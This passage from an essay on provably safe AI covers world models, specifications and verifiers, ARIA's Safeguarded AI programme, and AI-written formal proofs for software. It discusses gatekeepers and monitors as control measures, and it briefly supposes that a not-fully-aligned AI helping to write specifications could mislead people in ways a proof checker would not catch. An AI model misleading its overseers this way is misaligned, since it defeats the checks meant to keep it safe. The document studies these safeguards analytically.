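The invariant proof for the game with 21 counters reaches level 10 on the verifier scale, and the Isabelle proof about the king and rook endgame reaches level 9. The trained adversaries that beat KataGo belong around level 4 or 5. Dalrymple and colleagues want level 8 or above, and they consider level 9 sufficient if a small checker can confirm the proof.

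As the specification scale shows, correct play in a game is unusually easy to specify. A formal rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful. That works for an agent whose beliefs are stored as a list of formulas, but nobody has a reliable way to read beliefs from a large neural network.

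A simpler measure that stands in for harm, such as the number of complaints, may match people's judgement well in ordinary cases but fail once a capable system optimises for it. Chess does not have this problem, because its rules define winning completely.

Some specifications are easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody can define in logic what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in a camera image, but "the car does not hit anyone" is fairly easy to define given a world model that includes the positions of the car and the people.

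### How much a model error costs

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for applying a proof about a world model to the real world. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system stays safe for n steps when the model is right, then the real system stays safe for all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.1%, the guarantee is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. A 99% guarantee over 10,000 steps requires an error rate of about one in a million. This is a reason to approve a system only for a limited time, after which it must be approved again or switch to a safe mode. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest such time limits, along with a monitor that compares the model with what happens and a simpler backup system that can take over.

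People have to estimate ε from observations because the proof does not supply it. The guarantee about the real world therefore depends partly on the kind of evidence the proof was meant to improve on.

Human behaviour is particularly hard to model. The proposed solution is to treat people the way proofs about games treat the opponent, with a world model that lists everything a person might do, without probabilities, and a verifier that confirms the system is safe in every case. The rules of chess provide this list, but for a road somebody has to choose it. If the list leaves out pedestrians who run into the road, the guarantee doesn't cover them. If it allows any pedestrian to do so at any moment, a car may be able to meet the specification only by staying parked.

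### Proofs down to the hardware

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, had made a stronger claim in their 2023 paper, *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (artificial general intelligence). The 2024 paper recommends a portfolio of methods that includes ordinary tests.

The 2023 plan, as Dalrymple and colleagues summarise it, extends proofs down to the physical level. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, whose correct behaviour the proofs assumed. Engineers would therefore start with simple sensors, memory devices and processors, and prove from the laws of physics that each meets its specification and reveals any tampering. They would then combine these into larger systems whose proofs build on those of the parts.

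Some of the suggested applications need only short specifications. Examples are a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, AI hardware that works only in a certain place or for a certain time, and a DNA synthesizer that cannot make certain pathogens. The synthesizer is much easier to specify than the screening service in the table above, because it needs only a fixed list of forbidden sequences rather than a theory of disease that defines "anything that could help to make a pathogen".

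Tegmark and Omohundro also want to replace neural networks with ordinary, verifiable programs, at least in the most important modules. An AI could write such a program directly, or automated tools could work out the algorithm a trained network has learned and express it as code. This would go well beyond copying a Pong player into a small decision tree. It would work for KataGo only if the network contains an algorithm simple enough to extract and prove things about, and nobody knows whether it does.

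Dalrymple and colleagues use chess to explain why they prefer to keep the world model separate from the AI. They note that the rules of chess are much simpler than a good method of choosing moves, so in other domains, too, people may find it easier to write an understandable model than to understand a capable player. They call this an empirical question. The comparison is helpful, but people invented the rules of chess and can look them up. It suggests only that the rules of a hospital or an economy may be simpler than the skill of acting well there, not that they are simple.

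### Games against nature

Control problems with known physical laws lie between board games and the open world. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) describes them as *hybrid games*, in which players' choices alternate with continuous physical processes. One player, conventionally called Angel, is the controller. The other, Demon, makes all the choices the controller can't influence. As in a proof about chess, Angel needs a strategy that works whatever Demon does.

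In one of their five problems, a forest department has to keep prey and predators above minimum numbers. Let x be the number of prey and y the number of predators. Between the department's interventions, they change according to the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model of such populations:

x′ = ax − bxy
y′ = dxy − gy

Here x′ and y′ are the rates of change, and a, b, d and g are positive constants. The department can add animals but not remove them. Its funding is unpredictable, so Demon decides how long the department must wait for its next opportunity and how many rounds there are.

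The department can win by raising the prey to g/d and the predators to a/b. At these values the right-hand sides of both equations are zero, so the populations stay the same however long Demon waits. This works only if the minimum numbers do not exceed these values, which the theorem assumes.

The claim that both populations are above their minimums is not inductive. If there were already more than g/d prey, the department could not reduce them to the equilibrium. The proof therefore uses a stronger invariant:

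x_min ≤ x ≤ g/d and y_min ≤ y ≤ a/b.

From any such state, the department can bring the populations to the equilibrium by adding animals, and the populations remain there until the round ends. A few lines of reasoning thus cover infinitely many values of the constants and unlimited time.

Finding this proof requires an idea about the game and the right rules of inference, and for decades experts had to supply both. Kabra and colleagues gave the task to OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 analyses the game and proposes a proof script. KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for hybrid systems, runs the script and reports where it fails. GPT-5 then summarises the lessons from the attempt and tries again. KeYmaera X's own automation solved none of the five problems tested. GPT-5 solved two when given a plain list of all earlier attempts, and all five when it wrote summaries.

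They made two batches of four parallel runs for each problem, and each batch stopped at the first proof or when it had spent 12 dollars. In a separate experiment, the language model had to find a strategy as well as prove it correct, for at most 10 dollars:

| Problem | Cost of a proof, first and second batch | Cost of finding a strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Prey and predators | none found; $3.60 | $2.80 |
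| Train with air brakes | $7.00; $5.20 | $5.50 |
| Temperature of a chemical reaction | $2.00; $3.70 | $0.70 |
| Coolant in a nuclear power plant | $6.90; $5.80 | none found |
| Starting conditions for an oscillator | $3.30; $5.50 | $0.70 |

A human expert had needed about three days to prove the coolant problem by hand. The language model's first proof took 47 minutes.

The strategies are relations, like the first version of the king-and-rook strategy, and the proofs include the condition that the controller never gets stuck. The user describes in words which of several possible strategies they want. When Kabra and colleagues removed the step in which the language model first analyses the game, they still obtained verified strategies for three problems, but one was not the strategy the user had described. That strategy could still be proved correct because C did not include the user's description.

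Proofs like these are intended for control systems in cars, trains and aeroplanes. The world models there are accurate enough to be useful, but they are still approximations. The population equations ignore the fact that real animals come in whole numbers, catch diseases and are hard to count. If the department misses the equilibrium even slightly, the populations in the equations begin to cycle around it, and this proof no longer applies.

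### Can anybody write the world model?

The main objection to guaranteed safety for general AI concerns the model of the physical world that a proof would need. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. He adds that even with such rules, nobody could measure the initial conditions accurately enough to prove strong guarantees about a system acting in the real world.

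Dalrymple and colleagues partly accept the objection that the world is too complex to model. They agree that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells that don't follow from physical laws. People would have to infer these facts from data and allow for the remaining uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues still give three replies to the objection.

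One proposal is to include uncertainty about the world model in the model itself, so that the guarantee is weaker where knowledge is poor. This avoids overstating safety, but the guarantee may be too weak to be useful. For example, a proof that a medical system is at least 60% likely to be safe would not persuade a hospital to use it.

They also argue that the most alarming scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans. If an AI can do that, the world must be predictable enough for a sufficiently accurate model to exist. But the AI's model could be as hard to understand as KataGo's network, and then people could not audit it. An AI can also do damage without predicting much, just as a person can break a machine without understanding it.

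Their broadest reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. Every method does rely on assumptions, and explicit ones are easier to criticise, but the assumptions differ between methods. Relying on a test drive means assuming that later drives will resemble it, while relying on a proof means assuming that somebody has written down in advance everything that could matter. It therefore makes sense to use both tests and proofs, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend.

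They expected the other two parts to become easier as AI improved, because AI systems could suggest specifications, criticise them, find cases in which two versions differ, and do most of the proof writing. The prediction about proof writing has since largely come true.

### ARIA changes course

The largest attempt to implement the scheme changed direction because of this progress. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under David Dalrymple. Its current director, Ammann, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the original plan was to show that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies each output before letting it through.

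Part of the money was for teams that would train specialised AI systems to use the programme's tools. ARIA cancelled the selection in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) quotes Dalrymple's explanation that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought that general-purpose models would probably soon acquire the necessary skills anyway, and that more likely than not no team would have been selected.

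Ammann published the new plan in May 2026. These are the main changes:

| | 2024 plan | 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Training specialised AI | £18 million set aside | cancelled, and the money moved to tools |
| Tools for models, specifications and proofs | mainly for physical control systems | kept and expanded, also for software, hardware and scientific models |
| Applications | physical systems in safety-critical industries | cybersecurity first, then physical systems |
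| Wider aim | international agreement on gatekeepers | making society more resilient |

ARIA dropped the training because other companies were already producing what it would have paid for. It stopped aiming for a timely agreement on gatekeepers because one had become less likely, which is a political judgement and not evidence that gatekeepers would fail technically.

Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which once communicated over dedicated wires and now use the internet. HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, was a precedent. Its verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines such as a crewed helicopter. But the effort of writing such proofs had always grown quickly with the size of the system.

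The new plan keeps the three-part scheme. It still includes systems in which a neural network controls a physical process, backed by a monitor and a second controller. It also supports research on how people can check specifications, because once proofs are easy to produce, the specifications and assumptions are the main things left to trust. Ammann lists as an open question how much an AI that is not fully reliable or aligned can help with this work. An AI that helps people write a specification could mislead them in ways a proof checker would not detect.

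### Proofs for 123 libraries

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (December 2025) expected AI to transform the economics of verification and thought it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a proof checker. He was right about the economics, but the false proof that Lean accepted in July 2026 shows that he was too optimistic about proof checkers.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reported that Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the Lean proof in 11 days. The proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems. A month later, Anthropic applied similar methods to software that people use every day. Its *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

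The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small piece of code that passes the input to the library. Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these tests into theorems in four steps:

1. They compiled the test and the library into instructions for RISC-V, a type of processor.
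2. They stated the expected result of the test as a property of these instructions. For *every* input below 64 megabytes, the program must finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.
3. Claude wrote a proof.
4. The kernel of Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, checked it.

There are more than 10 to the power of 100 million of these inputs, so fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) puts the total length at 180 million lines. That is about 750,000 lines per entry point, nearly a hundred times the length of the Isabelle files about king and rook.

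Some proofs failed because the property was false. Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years and wrote fixes, so some of the theorems apply to corrected code. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with the specifications of programs that Claude could not prove correct.

Using compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler. The proofs instead rely on a model of the processor and of the Linux operating system. According to EconoTimes, the program must also run in a single thread, include all its libraries in one file, and have a fixed amount of memory. The theorems don't directly apply to the compiled code that runs on most phones and personal computers, because those devices don't use RISC-V processors. The theorems also don't cover functions that no chosen entry point reaches.

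The property also does not require the program's output to be correct. An image reader that returned a black rectangle for every file would satisfy it, as long as the test contained no assertion about the image. Ruling out crashes and memory errors is still valuable, because attackers often use memory errors to take control of a computer. Hardly anyone would dispute that programs should have this property, so it is well suited to being stated 239 times.

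Richer properties require more work on the specification. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (*AlphaProof Code*, November 2026) verified libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that protects messages in the Signal app. They proved, for example, that somebody who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. A team of AI agents at Google DeepMind wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proofs about the unmodified machine code. A person has to trust about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and the model of the processor. One trusted line for every 250 lines of proof is a good ratio, but that is still a lot to read carefully. An AI agent helped write the specifications under human guidance.

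Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to writing the specification. They distinguish between using AI and formal logic to find bugs, which already works very well, and establishing that code is correct, which depends on how someone has defined "correct". They work for a company that sells verification, but the Signal project supports their view.

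### Software that AI verifies, and AI itself

These results remove one objection to guaranteed safe AI. In 2024 it was reasonable to doubt that anyone would ever write millions of lines of proof about a real system, but AI systems now do so in weeks. Level 9 on the scale for verifiers has become practical for some ordinary software.

The other two parts, the world model and the specification, have advanced much less. The successful projects needed little progress on either because they verified software, which in this respect is closer to a board game than to a self-driving car. A processor's manual states what each instruction does to the memory and registers, so the world model for compiled code is almost as complete as the rules of chess. Existing tests supplied most of the specification for the 123 libraries.

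Claude and the agents at Google DeepMind served only as untrusted finders, and none of the theorems is about them. A theorem about Claude's choices would need Claude's weights in A and a formal account of acceptable behaviour in C. Claude's skill at writing proofs provides neither, and it is not evidence that Claude's choices are safe.

Verified software can still make AI systems safer from the outside. An AI agent works through operating systems, networks and access controls, and bugs in these could let it do things nobody permitted. Dalrymple and colleagues expected partial successes, including secure software and remote switches, to be possible even if their more ambitious plans fail. If somebody proves that an access control works, an agent can't get past it to read forbidden files, no matter what the agent does. But the proof would not stop the agent from giving dangerous advice to a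 person who is allowed to ask for it.
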